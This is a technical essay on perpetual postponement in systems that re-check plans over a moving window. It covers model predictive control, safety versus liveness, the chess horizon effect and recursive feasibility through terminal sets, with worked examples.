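# Perpetual postponement when a plan is re-verified over a moving window, and the procrastination paradox

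## Checking a plan over a window that moves with time

Many systems that run for a long time plan only a short way ahead. A building's heating controller, for example, plans the next few hours, carries out the first few minutes of that plan, and then makes a new plan from the building's current state. The period each plan covers is called the moving window, or receding horizon. It is always N steps long and moves forward one step each time the system takes a step. A natural way to gain assurance about such a system is to check each plan and let the system act only if the next N steps look acceptable.

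A check of this sort can pass every time it runs even though the outcome its designers wanted never happens. A harm can remain just beyond the window, or a necessary task can be postponed every time the plan is checked. This is perpetual postponement, and control engineers have found conditions that prevent it. A related problem, the procrastination paradox, appears in the theory of agents that rely on their own later decisions. Perpetual postponement might also arise under proposals for guaranteed-safe AI in which a verifier approves an AI system's plans a few steps at a time.

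### The loop

The procedure has six steps:

1. Observe the current state.
2. Make a plan for the next N steps.
3. Check the plan against the requirements.
4. Carry out the first step of the plan.
5. Shift the window forward by one step.
6. Go back to the beginning, with a fresh observation.

In the fourth step, as *Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control* (Fink, 2021) describes it, the controller applies only the first input of the sequence it has just computed and does not use the rest. With a window of twenty steps, it carries out the other nineteen planned inputs only if later plans include them again.

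In *Efficient Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, Findeisen, Allgöwer and colleagues simulate a distillation column that separates methanol from n-propanol. Their controller looks ten minutes ahead and computes a new plan every thirty seconds, so N is 20. It measures the temperature on two of the column's trays and estimates everything else, including the incoming feed, from those readings. Computing a plan takes up to about six seconds with the larger of their two models, so the controller plans from the state it predicts for the next thirty-second mark.

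The loop is the core of model predictive control (MPC), a method that repeatedly optimises a plan over a moving window and applies only its first step. The designer chooses a stage cost $\ell(x,u)$, the charge for spending one step in state $x$ while applying input $u$; a common choice is the squared distance from some target state plus the squared effort of the input. In the standard form that Köhler, Müller and Allgöwer (2023), in *Analysis and design of model predictive control frameworks for dynamic operation*, present, the controller looks for the inputs that minimise

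$$\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\ell(x_k,u_k)+V_f(x_N)$$

while every state and input along the way respects the constraints and the last state $x_N$ lies in a chosen set $X_f$. The extra cost $V_f$ and the set $X_f$ make up the terminal condition. They concern only the state in which the window ends, and their job is to stand in for the endless stretch of time after it. If the designer leaves them out, Findeisen and colleagues warn, one can in general say nothing about the stability or performance of the running system. A well-chosen terminal condition also secures recursive feasibility, the guarantee that if a plan passes now, some plan will pass at every later check.

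MPC plans and checks in a single computation, because the optimiser searches only among plans that meet the constraints. Other systems use one component to propose plans and another to approve or reject them. The arguments below apply to both kinds of system.

### Why not plan to the end?

Designers check a plan over a finite window mostly because the problem they would like to solve has no last step, and Köhler and colleagues call that problem typically intractable. Faster computers allow a longer window, but it is still finite.

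A second reason is that predictions get worse the further ahead they reach. Suppose a model's predictions are off by one percent at each step and the errors multiply. After 20 steps the prediction is off by about 22 percent, and after 100 steps it is off by a factor of 2.7. Real errors can grow faster or slower than this, and some systems damp them out. But for many systems, the details of a plan beyond some point are unlikely to match what happens, so checking that part of the plan is of little use.

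New information also keeps arriving. In an example from Köhler and colleagues, the best way to run a building's heating and ventilation depends on the outside temperature, the number of people inside and the price of energy, all of which fluctuate unpredictably. A controller that committed itself in the morning to a plan for the whole day would ignore anything it could have learned by noon. Replanning is usually why these systems work as well as they do. It also causes the problem, because a system that is free to revise its plan for good reasons is also free to revise the part that made the check pass.

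### The plan and the executed path

The plan is what the system intends at one moment. The executed path is the chain of first steps that it actually takes. Findeisen and colleagues note that with a finite window the path differs from the predictions, and this does not depend on the model being wrong. Each shift brings into view a step that the previous optimisation left out of account, and the best plan for the new window may not be a continuation of the old one. (With an exact model, an unlimited window and a fixed way of adding up costs, the remainder of yesterday's best plan would still be a best plan today.)

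So a property that holds for every plan need not hold for the path. Take a pump with a worn seal, and a rule that every plan must include replacing the seal within three days:

- Monday's plan: run Monday, run Tuesday, replace the seal on Wednesday.
- Tuesday's plan: run Tuesday, run Wednesday, replace the seal on Thursday.
- Wednesday's plan: run Wednesday, run Thursday, replace the seal on Friday.

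Every plan includes the repair, and every check passes. But the action taken each day is "run," and if the pattern continues, nobody ever replaces the seal. This can happen whenever replacing the seal on the last permitted day looks slightly cheaper than replacing it today, even if the planner acts in good faith and its model is accurate.

Only the first step of each plan becomes part of the path. If the rule had required the first step of every plan to keep the pressure below some limit, the pressure would stay below that limit on every day of the path, provided the model predicts that step correctly.

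British fiscal policy is a real case, with years in place of days. The rule that Institute for Government (2024) described as binding at the time required debt to be forecast to fall in five years' time. Each year's forecast has a new fifth year, so the predicted fall can be put off by a year each time. The institute pointed out that a government could comply without debt ever falling as a share of GDP. It added that since 2010 governments had tended to announce "temporary" giveaways together with plans for later tightening that never materialised. The debt rule that the government set in October 2024 is also a rolling one, according to the institute's *Fiscal rules in the UK since 1997*.

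The Institute for Fiscal Studies, in a paper on rethinking the UK's fiscal framework, reaches much the same conclusion: under rolling targets, governments always promise to tighten policy later and rarely, if ever, do it. This case is less clear-cut than the pump. The institute acknowledges that the shocks of the last two decades would have strained any set of rules, and some of the promised tightening was presumably abandoned because of those shocks rather than the rolling date. Still, the wording of the rule is enough to show that a government can comply fully while debt never falls.

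### Safety and liveness

In computer science, "the pressure must stay below the limit" is a safety property, which states that something will not happen, and "debt must fall" is a liveness property, which states that something must happen. Lamport (1977) drew this distinction in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, and later described safety as what a program is allowed to do and liveness as what it must eventually do.

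One of Lamport's examples is a program in which a producer puts messages into a buffer of fixed size and a consumer takes them out. The safety property is that the producer never puts a message into a full buffer, and the liveness property is that the consumer eventually takes every message. If the producer gets every turn, the buffer fills up and the producer keeps checking for room forever. The buffer never overflows, but the consumer never receives a message, so a system can satisfy its safety property without making progress. Lamport notes that runs which always choose the same process don't affect the safety proof, but that they have to be excluded before anything can be proved about liveness.

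Lamport's definitions were informal. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction exact. They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states (a program that stops repeats its final state forever) and a property as a set of such sequences, namely those that count as acceptable. Then:

- P is a safety property if every execution outside P has some finite opening stretch that no continuation can bring back into P.
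- P is a liveness property if every finite stretch of states, whatever it contains, has some continuation that puts the whole sequence in P.

A violation of safety happens at an identifiable point and cannot be remedied afterwards. For liveness, Alpern and Schneider write that "no partial execution is irremediable", meaning that whatever has happened so far, the required event can still happen later.

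Checking a plan over a window of N steps can refute a safety property but never a liveness property, because the window is finite however large N is. If a buffer overflows during the planned steps, the check has found a violation that no later step can undo. But a plan that doesn't deliver a message within the window hasn't violated the requirement to deliver it eventually, since the delivery could still come at step N+1 or step N+1,000,000.

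A window can show that an overflow will happen, but it cannot confirm that none ever will, because one could occur just past the window's edge. The definition of liveness also covers all sequences of states, including ones that no real machine could produce. If the pump has burned out and there is no spare, an engineer who knows this can conclude that nobody will ever replace the seal and restart the pump. That conclusion depends on knowing what the machine can and cannot do, since the absence of a repair from the next N steps would not be enough to support it.

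A fixed date turns the goal into a safety property. "Replace the seal by Friday" is one because, if the seal hasn't been replaced, the violation can be observed on Saturday morning. "Replace the seal within three days" sets no effective deadline if the three days are counted afresh each morning, because the due date becomes a day later each day and the replacement can be postponed forever without missing it.

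Most requirements in practice mix the two. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Their example is total correctness, which requires that a program never stop with a wrong answer (safety) and that it eventually stop (liveness). Someone designing a limited-horizon check can therefore split any requirement into a part whose violation could be detected within a window and a part whose violation could not. Proving safety means finding a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves, while proving liveness means finding a quantity that keeps falling and cannot fall forever.

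### Two things that can be put off

Perpetual postponement covers two situations that deserve separate treatment, since one of them is often harmless.

A system that re-checks its plan over a moving window can keep pushing a harm past the window's edge. The classic example comes from computer chess. In *Chess as Problem Solving*, Berliner (1974) studied programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead and then score the resulting position, so a loss beyond that depth does not affect the score. He called the result the horizon effect. In one of his positions, White is about to lose a bishop, which a black pawn can trap by advancing, and the program looks three moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately. It finds that it can offer a pawn first. Black's capture of that pawn uses up part of the search, so the trapping of the bishop falls beyond the search depth and the program scores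 the bishop as safe. One turn later the threat is back. The program now looks for something else to give up that is worth less than a bishop, and the likely next choice is to trade a rook for one of Black's bishops. Berliner reported programs that did this for five or six moves in a row and went from well ahead to hopelessly behind.

Programmers had already tried to fix this by searching the preferred line two moves further to see whether the threat had gone. The extra search catches threats that take a single move to carry out but misses slower ones, and Berliner concluded that "merely shifting the horizon" could not deal with the problem adequately.

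Postponing a harm is a failure only if the harm later arrives or if holding it off uses up something limited. While the crew of a leaking ship run a working pump, the ship stays some hours away from sinking. If the pump draws on a supply that never runs out, they can go on indefinitely and the ship will never sink. If the pump burns diesel and there are forty hours of it on board, a check covering the next ten hours will pass for the first thirty hours, and during those hours the crew may do nothing about finding a harbour. In Berliner's position, the program gave up pieces to put off losing the bishop and would lose it anyway.

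In the other situation, the system puts off an action that somebody requires of it, as with the pump's seal, the undelivered messages and the reduction in debt, and the delay itself is the failure. The requirement can go unmet without anything running out or any disaster following, which makes this kind of failure harder to notice from inside the system. One more day of delay usually does little harm. Akerlof's *Procrastination and Obedience* bases a theory of human procrastination on repeated decisions whose small losses add up. The people in his theory have preferences that are inconsistent over time, but a planner with a moving window can procrastinate even if its preferences are consistent. It compares replacing the seal today with replacing it on the last day the rule allows, finds the later date slightly cheaper, and makes the same comparison the next morning with both dates moved on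 by one day.

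## Working out what the repeated check lets through

A small example shows what a repeated check permits. The level of sludge in a tank starts at 0, grows by 1 at every step and does harm when it goes above 10. Cleaning the tank takes L steps, where L is the lead time, the number of steps needed to avert a harm once the averting action begins. The sludge keeps growing during the clean-up and drops to 0 at the end of the last step. The system always finishes a clean-up it has started.

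The model is exact and the window is N = 3, so a plan passes if the stock is at 10 or below after each of the next three steps. The planner incurs a penalty for cleaning but not for waiting, so it leaves out the clean-up as long as a plan without one passes. When it has to include one, it picks the latest start that passes.

### A clean-up that takes two steps

With L = 2, the system behaves like this:

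| Stock now | Next three steps if it only waits | Plan chosen | Action taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6 | at most 9: passes | wait, wait, wait | wait |
| 7 | 8, 9, 10: passes | wait, wait, wait | wait |
| 8 | 9, 10, 11: fails | wait, clean, clean (9, 10, 0) | wait |
| 9 | 10, 11, 12: fails | clean, clean, wait (10, 0, 1) | start cleaning |
| 10 | clean-up half done | finish cleaning (0, 1, 2) | finish cleaning |

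When the stock reaches 8, the plan must include a clean-up for the first time, but the clean-up can still be delayed by one step, which is no longer possible at 9. The stock peaks at exactly 10, falls to 0, and the cycle repeats every eleven steps without ever doing harm.

The check has worked, but with no margin. If a clean-up that started at 9 took three steps instead of the predicted two, the stock would reach 11 before it finished. A longer window wouldn't help. With N = 8, the planner has to include a clean-up in its plan once the stock reaches 3, but it would still schedule the start for stock 9. A designer who wants a margin has to add it another way, for instance by requiring plans to keep the stock at 8 or below.

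### A clean-up that takes five steps

If L = 5 and nothing else changes, a clean-up that starts at stock 6 takes the tank through 7, 8, 9 and 10, then back to 0. One that starts at 7 reaches 11 a step before it finishes, so 6 is the highest stock at which starting a clean-up is still useful.

| Stock now | Next three steps, cleaning or not | Check | Highest stock if cleaning starts now |
|---|---|---|---|
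| 5 | 6, 7, 8 | passes | 9 |
| 6 | 7, 8, 9 | passes | 10 |
| 7 | 8, 9, 10 | passes | 11 |
| 8 | 9, 10, 11 | fails | 12 |

The system waits at steps 6 and 7 because waiting passes the check. The check first fails at step 8, when no plan passes. By then the harm is certain, because the last chance to prevent it was at step 6.

The second column has only one set of numbers because a clean-up makes no difference to the next three steps. Its benefit arrives on the fifth step, after the window ends. Within the window a clean-up has only a downside, so the planner has no reason to start one at any stock level.

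In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) call a state irrecoverable if nothing bad has happened yet but every sequence of actions leads to harm. Stock 7 is such a state. They assume harm always follows within some number of steps, H\*, and say the look-ahead should ideally exceed H\*. In the tank, H\* is 4 because the stock goes from 7 to 11 in four steps, so the look-ahead should be at least 5, which is L. A four-step look-ahead would be enough to recognise that 7 is irrecoverable once the stock is there. To keep the stock from reaching 7, waiting must fail the check at 6, which takes a fifth step.

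*Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* (2023) calls a state k-irrecoverable if it is sure to become unsafe within k steps whatever the controller does. In the table, a three-step check rejects stock 8, which is 3-irrecoverable, but accepts stock 7, which is only 4-irrecoverable.

Control engineers know this failure well. In one of Fink's simulations, with a window of five steps, a plan passes although its last state lies on the edge of the permitted region, and at the next step no input keeps the system inside. *Feasibility Enhancement of Constrained Receding Horizon Control Using Generalized Control Barrier Function* (Ma, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes a case in which plans exist at two successive steps but not at the third, and notes that this can happen even with a perfect model. The paper also simulates a car following another under cruise control, in steps of a tenth of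 a second. When the controller applied the safe-distance rule only to the first 10 steps of each plan, the car tended to brake too weakly or accelerate, and it broke the rule. There were no violations when the rule covered all 50 steps.

A terminal condition can solve the problem without a longer window. For example, *Unifying Decision Making and Trajectory Planning in Automated Driving* (2026) requires a car's plan to end in a state from which a collision-free stop is guaranteed.

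### How long the window has to be

For the tank, the minimum window length takes two lines to derive. Let s be the current stock.

- Waiting passes as long as s + N ≤ 10. The planner first has to include a clean-up at s = 11 − N.
- A clean-up works as long as s + L − 1 ≤ 10. The last useful start is at s = 11 − L.

The planner has to be forced into action no later than the last useful start, so 11 − N ≤ 11 − L, which means

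$$N \ge L.$$

With N = 3, a three-step clean-up is just short enough to work, and a four-step clean-up is one step too long. At stock 8, the system starts the three-step clean-up at once, and the stock goes to 9, 10 and 0.

The result doesn't depend on the limit of 10, or on the growth rate, provided the rate is constant. If the tank could hold 100 before doing harm, the five-step clean-up would still come too late, only ninety steps later. How often the system checks does matter, because if it carries out m steps of each plan before checking again, the stock can rise by m between checks. The condition then becomes N ≥ L + m − 1.

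Self-driving cars must meet the same condition, with the time needed to stop as the lead time. Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer (2018), in *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification*, set the window to the time the car needs to reach a safe state. At 9 metres per second, braking at 4 metres per second squared, that is 2.25 seconds. *Guaranteed Safe Reachability-based Trajectory Design* (2019) also accounts for the gap between checks by requiring each planned trajectory to be long enough for the car to drive until the next plan is due and then, if no plan has arrived, brake to a stop.

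The tank has a fixed L, which makes it easier than most real systems. A car going twice as fast takes twice as long to stop at the same braking rate, so a window that is long enough in town can be too short on a motorway. L is also partly a design choice. Orzechowski and colleagues could have halved the window by assuming braking at 8 metres per second squared, which their simulated car can manage. They chose gentler braking for comfort, but they note that other road users could be in more places over a longer window, so fewer plans pass and the car drives more cautiously.

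For complicated systems, there may be no way to find the required length. *Receding-Constraint Model Predictive Control using a Learned Approximate Control-Invariant Set* (2023) states that a sufficiently long window secures recursive feasibility, but that in general one cannot know that length, and it may be too long to compute with. Choosing a very large N is not a safe solution either. *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions* (2022) tried several window lengths for a learning system called SPICE. A one-step window usually gave poor safety, because the system easily ended up in a state with no safe action. On a task with an obstacle, violations fell as the window grew. But a longer window could also produce more violations, because the model's imprecision accumulated with each step of look-ahead. Five steps worked reasonably well on most tasks.

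The condition N ≥ L also assumes that the model includes the harm. Orzechowski and colleagues simulated a T-junction where a container hides an approaching car. When the planner predicted the movements of only the vehicles it could detect, the car it controlled kept its speed for 2.1 seconds, then braked as hard as it could, too late to avoid a collision unless the other driver reacted. A longer window would not have helped, because the hidden car was missing from every prediction. Their method assumes that any hidden stretch of relevant road might contain a vehicle. When the planner used this method, its car slowed down in time.

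### A clean-up that every plan contains

Without the limit, no amount of sludge fails the check, and the only requirement is that every plan contain a clean-up within its three steps. Suppose that a clean-up takes a single step and costs 100, and that the planner discounts costs by one percent for each step of delay. The clean-up then counts as 100 if it comes first in the plan, 99 if it comes second and about 98 if it comes third, so the planner puts it third.

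| Check | Stock before | Plan | Clean-up due at step | Action taken | Stock after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | wait, wait, clean | 3 | wait | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | wait, wait, clean | 4 | wait | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | wait, wait, clean | 5 | wait | 3 |
| … | … | … | … | … | … |
| 100 | 99 | wait, wait, clean | 102 | wait | 100 |

After 100 passed checks, the stock is 100 and the tank has not been clean since the first step. The window is three times the lead time, so N ≥ L holds, but this does not prevent the postponement. With N = 50, the clean-up would always be 50 steps away.

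Without the requirement, this planner would never clean, because never cleaning carries no penalty. The requirement was meant to prevent that, but as with the pump's seal, it constrains only the plans, not what the planner does.

Moving the clean-up from first place to second saves 1, so a penalty of more than 1 for each step that the tank stays dirty would make the planner clean immediately. *Time-Inconsistent Planning* (Kleinberg and Oren, 2014) gives the corresponding condition for Akerlof's story about a package that he kept meaning to post. Posting it takes an effort c, each day of delay carries a penalty x, and the sender counts today's effort as b times its real size, with b greater than 1. He puts it off whenever (b − 1)c > x. If c is 20, b is 1.2 and x is 3, waiting looks better by 1 every day. In the paper's version, the package must go out by day n, so he posts it then, but cleaning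 the tank has no deadline.

Robots might get stuck in much the same way. In *The Irrational Machine*, Howard (2025) describes what he calls paralysis, in which a robot keeps planning and evaluating routes but doesn't move. Small penalties for committing to a route can make doing nothing look slightly better each time the robot replans.

Even an infinite window does not always prevent postponement. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes an agent with a reservoir of utility that doubles in value at each step and needs a fixed amount of upkeep. An agent that reasons as if it had forever never taps the reservoir, yet bears the upkeep at every step. A fixed deadline does help in the tank example, and so does a progress measure, which is a quantity that has to fall until the task is done. *Receding Horizon Temporal Logic Control for Finite Deterministic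 Systems* (Ding, Lazar and Belta, 2012) uses both ideas in one controller.

### A harm that costs more to hold off each time

In the last variant, the stock has reached 10 and nobody can clean the tank. The system can hold the stock at 10 for one more step by drawing on a budget of 1,000. The first postponement uses 1, the second 2, the third 4, and so on.

| Postponement | Price | Spent in total | Left |
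|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 999 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 997 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 993 |
| 4 | 8 | 15 | 985 |
| 5 | 16 | 31 | 969 |
| 6 | 32 | 63 | 937 |
| 7 | 64 | 127 | 873 |
| 8 | 128 | 255 | 745 |
| 9 | 256 | 511 | 489 |
| 10 | 512 | – | unaffordable |

The first n postponements use up a total of 2ⁿ − 1 units of the budget, so the budget covers nine postponements. A budget of a million units would cover only nineteen.

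The check gives warning only if the model includes the budget. If the model tracks only the stock, the check passes nine times and the money runs out on the tenth. If it also tracks the budget, a three-step check fails at the eighth postponement, because the next three would cost 896 and only 873 is left. The remaining money still covers two more postponements, which allows just enough time for a free remedy with a lead time of three steps.

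But the remedy may have to come out of the same budget. Suppose a permanent repair becomes available for 900. Before the seventh postponement the system has 937 and could pay for it. The check passes because the next three postponements cost only 448, and the planner postpones because it prefers paying 64 now to paying 900. The system then has 873 left and can never afford the repair.

How long the system can hold off the harm depends on how much of the budget each step uses. If every step used 1 unit, the budget would last for a thousand steps, like the diesel on the leaking ship. If the first step used 1 unit and each later step used half as much as the one before, the total would never reach 2 and the system could hold the harm off forever.

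Kleinberg and Oren study a variant in which waiting takes no effort, but the task takes more effort each day the agent waits. Suppose the effort required grows by half daily and the agent counts future effort at half its size. Doing the task tomorrow then always seems to take three quarters of the effort of doing it today, so the agent waits. If it has to finish after ten days, the task takes about 58 times the original effort.

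### Telling the four outcomes apart

| Outcome | In the tank | Question that identifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Averted late | L = 2: cleaning starts at 9 and the stock peaks at 10 | When waiting first fails the check, can the action still finish in time? |
| Discovered too late | L = 5: waiting passes at 7, and at 8 no plan passes | Can waiting pass the check after the last useful start? |
| Never acted on | No limit: 100 passed checks and a stock of 100 | Could every check pass forever without the action once being the first step? |
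| Held off until a resource runs out | Doubling price: the tenth postponement is unaffordable | Does each postponement use up something limited, and when will it be gone? |

A designer needs a figure for the lead time to answer the first two questions. The designer can often answer the third from the wording of the requirement alone, before building a model. It makes sense to ask it first, because no choice of N will fix a requirement that the planner can satisfy by promising to act later. Answering the fourth requires listing what each postponement uses up, including things the model leaves out.

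Changing one fact about the system can change the answers. If the example where the clean-up is always two steps away has its limit of 10 again, the same planner, which still dislikes cleaning, will wait until the stock reaches 10 and then clean the tank in one step.

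## Making sure that a plan which passes now can pass again

In the tank with the five-step clean-up, waiting passed the check at stock 6 and stock 7, but at stock 8 no plan passed. If a check has recursive feasibility, following a plan that passes never leads to a state where no plan passes. Control engineers usually ensure this with a terminal condition on each plan's last state.

### The definition and the proof

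Let $f(x,u)$ be the state that follows when the system applies input $u$ in state $x$. Let $X$ be the set of permitted states and $U$ the set of permitted inputs. A plan $(u_0,\dots,u_{N-1})$ passes the check if all its inputs lie in $U$, all the states it leads through lie in $X$, and its last state $x_N$ lies in a smaller terminal set $X_f$. Write $\mathcal F(x)$ for the set of plans that pass from state $x$. The check is recursively feasible if, for every state $x$ and every plan in $\mathcal F(x)$ with first input $u_0$,

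$$\mathcal F\big(f(x,u_0)\big)\neq\varnothing .$$

The definition covers every passing plan because the designer does not know which one the planner will pick.

The proof needs the terminal set to be invariant, which means that for each state $x$ in $X_f$ there is a permitted input $\kappa(x)$ such that $f(x,\kappa(x))$ is in $X_f$ again. The rule $\kappa$ is called the terminal controller. The argument, which Fink gives for linear systems, then runs as follows:

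1. At the current check, the plan $u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}$ passes. It leads through $x_1,\dots,x_N$, and $x_N$ is in $X_f$.
2. The system applies $u_0$ and arrives in $x_1$, as predicted.
3. Drop $u_0$ from the old plan and append one step of the terminal controller. The new plan is $u_1,\dots,u_{N-1},\kappa(x_N)$.
4. The new plan leads through $x_2,\dots,x_N$, which the previous check already approved, and ends in $f(x_N,\kappa(x_N))$, which is in $X_f$ because $X_f$ is invariant.
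5. So at least one plan passes the next check, and the same reasoning applies to the check after that.

The planner doesn't have to use the plan from step 3, and it may well find one that scores better on the cost function. The proof only needs a passing plan to be available. It doesn't use the cost function, so the guarantee holds whatever the planner is trying to achieve. The guarantee does require a first plan to have passed, so it doesn't cover a system that starts in a state from which no plan passes.

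The system can also carry out several steps before it plans again. *Safety-Aware Dimension Selection for Reduced-Order Model Predictive Control* (Asadi and Sharma, 2026) proves that a plan still exists after any number of steps up to N. The proof appends one terminal step to the plan for each step the system has carried out. After all N steps, the system is inside the terminal set and can stay there.

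### A cart that runs out of plans

Fink's simulation with a five-step window shows what happens without a terminal set. The system behaves like a cart on a track, and its position and speed must each stay between −10 and 10. Each step lasts 0.05 time units and the acceleration is limited to 20 in either direction, so one step can change the speed by at most 1. The cart starts at position 7.3 with speed 10, heading for the end of the track.

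The cart needs ten steps of full braking to stop from speed 10, and in that time it travels 0.05 × (10 + 9 + … + 1) = 2.75. The furthest position from which it can still stop in time is therefore 7.25, which the tutorial presumably rounds to 7.3. The lead time L is ten steps and the window N is five, so the window is too short to satisfy the rule N ≥ L.

The optimiser finds a plan at each of the first five checks and none at the sixth. Full braking from the start would have saved the cart, but nothing within the first windows required it.

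In the second run, Fink keeps the five-step window and adds a terminal set of all states from which the cart can come to rest at the centre of the track without breaking a limit. The controller now brakes at the maximum of 20 in the first steps and eases off later, and the optimiser finds a plan at every step. But the starting state lies on the edge of the set of states from which a passing plan exists, and Fink notes that a slight change to it can leave the optimiser without a solution again.

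### What the proof assumes

The second step of the proof assumes that the model is exact. If the cart arrives somewhere other than $x_1$, the rest of the old plan starts from the wrong place and may break a limit.

The present step can be safe even if the model is inexact. Talaei, Olshevsky and colleagues (2026), in *Network Epidemic Control via Model Predictive Control*, design a controller that decides how strictly each region isolates infected people. They require the isolation rates applied now to make infections decline at a chosen minimum rate, and they calculate this from the measured state and the current transmission rate, so the decline over the coming interval doesn't depend on the forecast for later intervals. If that forecast is wrong, the controller may lose the guarantee that an acceptable plan will exist next time.

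A designer can allow for errors if they are bounded. Suppose each step adds an error of at most $w$ and the system multiplies existing errors by at most $\rho$. The error after $j+1$ steps is then at most

$$r_{j+1}=\rho\, r_j+w ,$$

and the planner can keep the predicted state at least $r_j$ away from every limit. Asadi and Sharma use a recursion of this form to account for the errors of a simplified model. In their example $\rho$ is 1.215, so an error in the first predicted state can be about 2.6 times as large by the sixth. The margins use up room, and with a long window and a large $\rho$ there may be none left. One remedy is to add a second controller that keeps pulling the system back towards the planned path, so that it stays inside a tube around the plan. The terminal set must also be one in which the system can stay under every disturbance up to the bound. If disturbances can be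 arbitrarily large, no margin is enough.

The third assumption is that the designer knows an invariant set. For a linear system such as the cart, a computer can build one by starting from the resting state, adding every state from which one permitted input leads into the set, and repeating until the set stops growing. For nonlinear systems, *Receding-Constraint Model Predictive Control using a Learned Approximate Control-Invariant Set* states that one cannot compute the exact set in general, and that the classic guarantee does not hold with an approximate one.

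An approximation that is too small can be unsafe, because part of an invariant set need not be invariant. In the tank, the system can keep the stock at 10 or below forever, but it cannot keep it between 2 and 4, because waiting takes it from 4 to 5 and a clean-up eventually takes it to 0. A plan that ends at 4 would pass a check that used 2 to 4 as the terminal set, but the appended step in the proof would fail.

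Sometimes we can find the set from what we know about the system. In the epidemic model of Talaei and colleagues, the number of people who can still be infected never rises, so if maximum isolation is enough to contain the disease today, even at the highest transmission rate considered, it will be enough tomorrow. The states in which it is enough form an invariant set. But if maximum isolation is too weak to contain the disease in a fully susceptible population, the set contains only states in which enough people have already been infected.

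In practice, the planner also has to find the plan that the proof shows exists. Many solvers for nonlinear problems search locally and can miss it. One fix, suggested by the proof, is to give the solver the plan from step 3 as its starting point.

### Choosing a terminal set, or a longer window

The smallest terminal set is a single resting state. It is easy to find, but every plan must then bring the system to rest within N steps, which is impossible from many harmless states. A longer window helps because it gives the system more time to come to rest. If the terminal set is instead the largest invariant set, a plan exists from every state in which the system can be kept safe, so a longer window does not improve safety.

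Computing a large set in advance can save a lot of computation later. Olucak, de Oliveira and Cunis (2025), in *Safe-by-Design*, precompute an approximate safe set and an approximate long-run cost for a satellite similar to the Hubble telescope, then control it with a window of almost zero length. The precomputation took 72 seconds. After that, choosing an action took 0.003 milliseconds on average, compared with about 1,009 milliseconds for ordinary nonlinear MPC, whose slowest computation took almost 12 seconds. The satellite needed a new action every 100 milliseconds, so ordinary MPC was too slow to use. However, the precomputed set is valid for only one target orientation, and its quality depends on the kind of polynomial chosen to describe it. The simulated satellite also matched the model exactly, so the results don't show how well the method handles model errors.

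A designer who has no terminal set can lengthen the window and hope that it is long enough. Wang, Jordana and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Performant Deployment of Autonomous Systems via Model Predictive Control*, compare this with a terminal constraint from reachability analysis, which works out the states from which the system can avoid harm. They start from a function $l(x)$ that is negative when a state breaks a constraint, and compute

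$$V(x)=\sup_{u}\;\min_{t\ge 0}\; l\big(x(t)\big),$$

the worst margin the system will ever have if it acts as safely as possible from $x$ on. The condition $V(x_N)\ge 0$ then admits every state from which safety is possible and no others. In their first simulation, a car had to drive around obstacles to a goal, with a step of a hundredth of a second:

| Window | Success without terminal constraint | Success with it |
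|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 80% | 100% |
| 20 steps | 90% | 100% |
| 40 steps | 98% | 99% |

The ten-step window with the constraint did better than the forty-step window without it. At forty steps, the results with and without the constraint differ by a single trial, which is weak evidence. The one failure with the constraint may come from approximating $V$, since the proof assumes an exact function and the computer calculated values on a grid. The constraint made the car slightly more cautious. With a twenty-step window, the constrained car did better than the unconstrained car on task cost in only 46 percent of trials.

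The grid for the car, which has four state variables, has 3.75 million points. A grid is infeasible for the robot arm in the second simulation, which has twelve, so Wang and colleagues trained a neural network to approximate $V$. The arm succeeded in 11 of 15 trials with the constraint and in 3 of 15 without it. They acknowledge that the method gives no formal guarantee when $V$ is learned.

### Barrier functions and predictive safety filters

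A barrier function assigns each state a number that is zero or more only in a set where the system can be kept forever. Wiltz, Tan and Dimarogonas (2023), in *Construction of Control Barrier Functions Using Predictions with Finite Horizon*, show how to build one from finite predictions without knowing that set beforehand. They need only a known region $F$ that lies inside an invariant set with some margin. Among the paths from a state that reach $F$ within a time $T$, they look for the one that stays farthest from harm at its closest point. The distance at that point is the barrier function's value for the state.

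Their example is a vehicle that cannot stop because its speed has a positive minimum. It has no resting state to use as a terminal set, but it can always drive in a circle, so any position far enough from an obstacle to leave room for the circle belongs to $F$, whichever way the vehicle is facing. The time $T$ must be at least as long as the vehicle needs to reach $F$ from any permitted state outside it, so the prediction must still cover a kind of lead time.

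The method's drawback is that it requires solving an optimisation problem for each of many sampled states, though only the states near the obstacle matter. Wiltz and colleagues recommend it for systems that have few state variables and need new inputs very often, and suggest MPC as an option for other systems.

One use for such a function is a safety filter, which replaces another controller's proposed input with the nearest input that keeps the system safe. In their simulation, a simple controller steers the vehicle along a straight line and the filter steers it around the obstacles. When they replaced the barrier function with the plain distance to the obstacles, the filter could be left with no acceptable input, as the cart was.

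A predictive safety filter does the same job by planning. At each step it solves

$$\min_{(u_0,\dots,u_{N-1})\,\in\,\mathcal F(x)}\;\lVert u_0-u_{\text{proposed}}\rVert^2$$

and applies $u_0$. If some passing plan begins with the proposed input, the filter leaves the input unchanged. Otherwise it picks the passing plan whose first input is closest. Wiltz and colleagues point out that this is a special case of an MPC problem for which they prove recursive feasibility. The filter has only a different cost, and the cost plays no part in the proof.

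The proposing controller therefore doesn't need to be reliable, provided the model and the terminal set are correct. Wang and colleagues describe a related arrangement for robots, in which a language model turns a user's request into a cost function and MPC enforces the constraints whatever that cost function is. They prefer this to a filter, which they call myopic because it corrects each input as it arrives and tends to make the robot worse at its task.

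### Stored fallback plans

The system can also use the plan from step 3 of the proof directly. It stores the unused part of the last plan that passed, and if no new plan passes, it follows the stored part and then hands over to the terminal controller. In Asadi and Sharma's scheme, the planner first tries a small model of a 160-dimensional system, then larger ones until it finds a plan it can verify. If it finds none, it applies the next stored input. In the run they show in detail, the verified controller stayed safe, while a planner that used the smallest model without verification repeatedly crossed the safety boundary.

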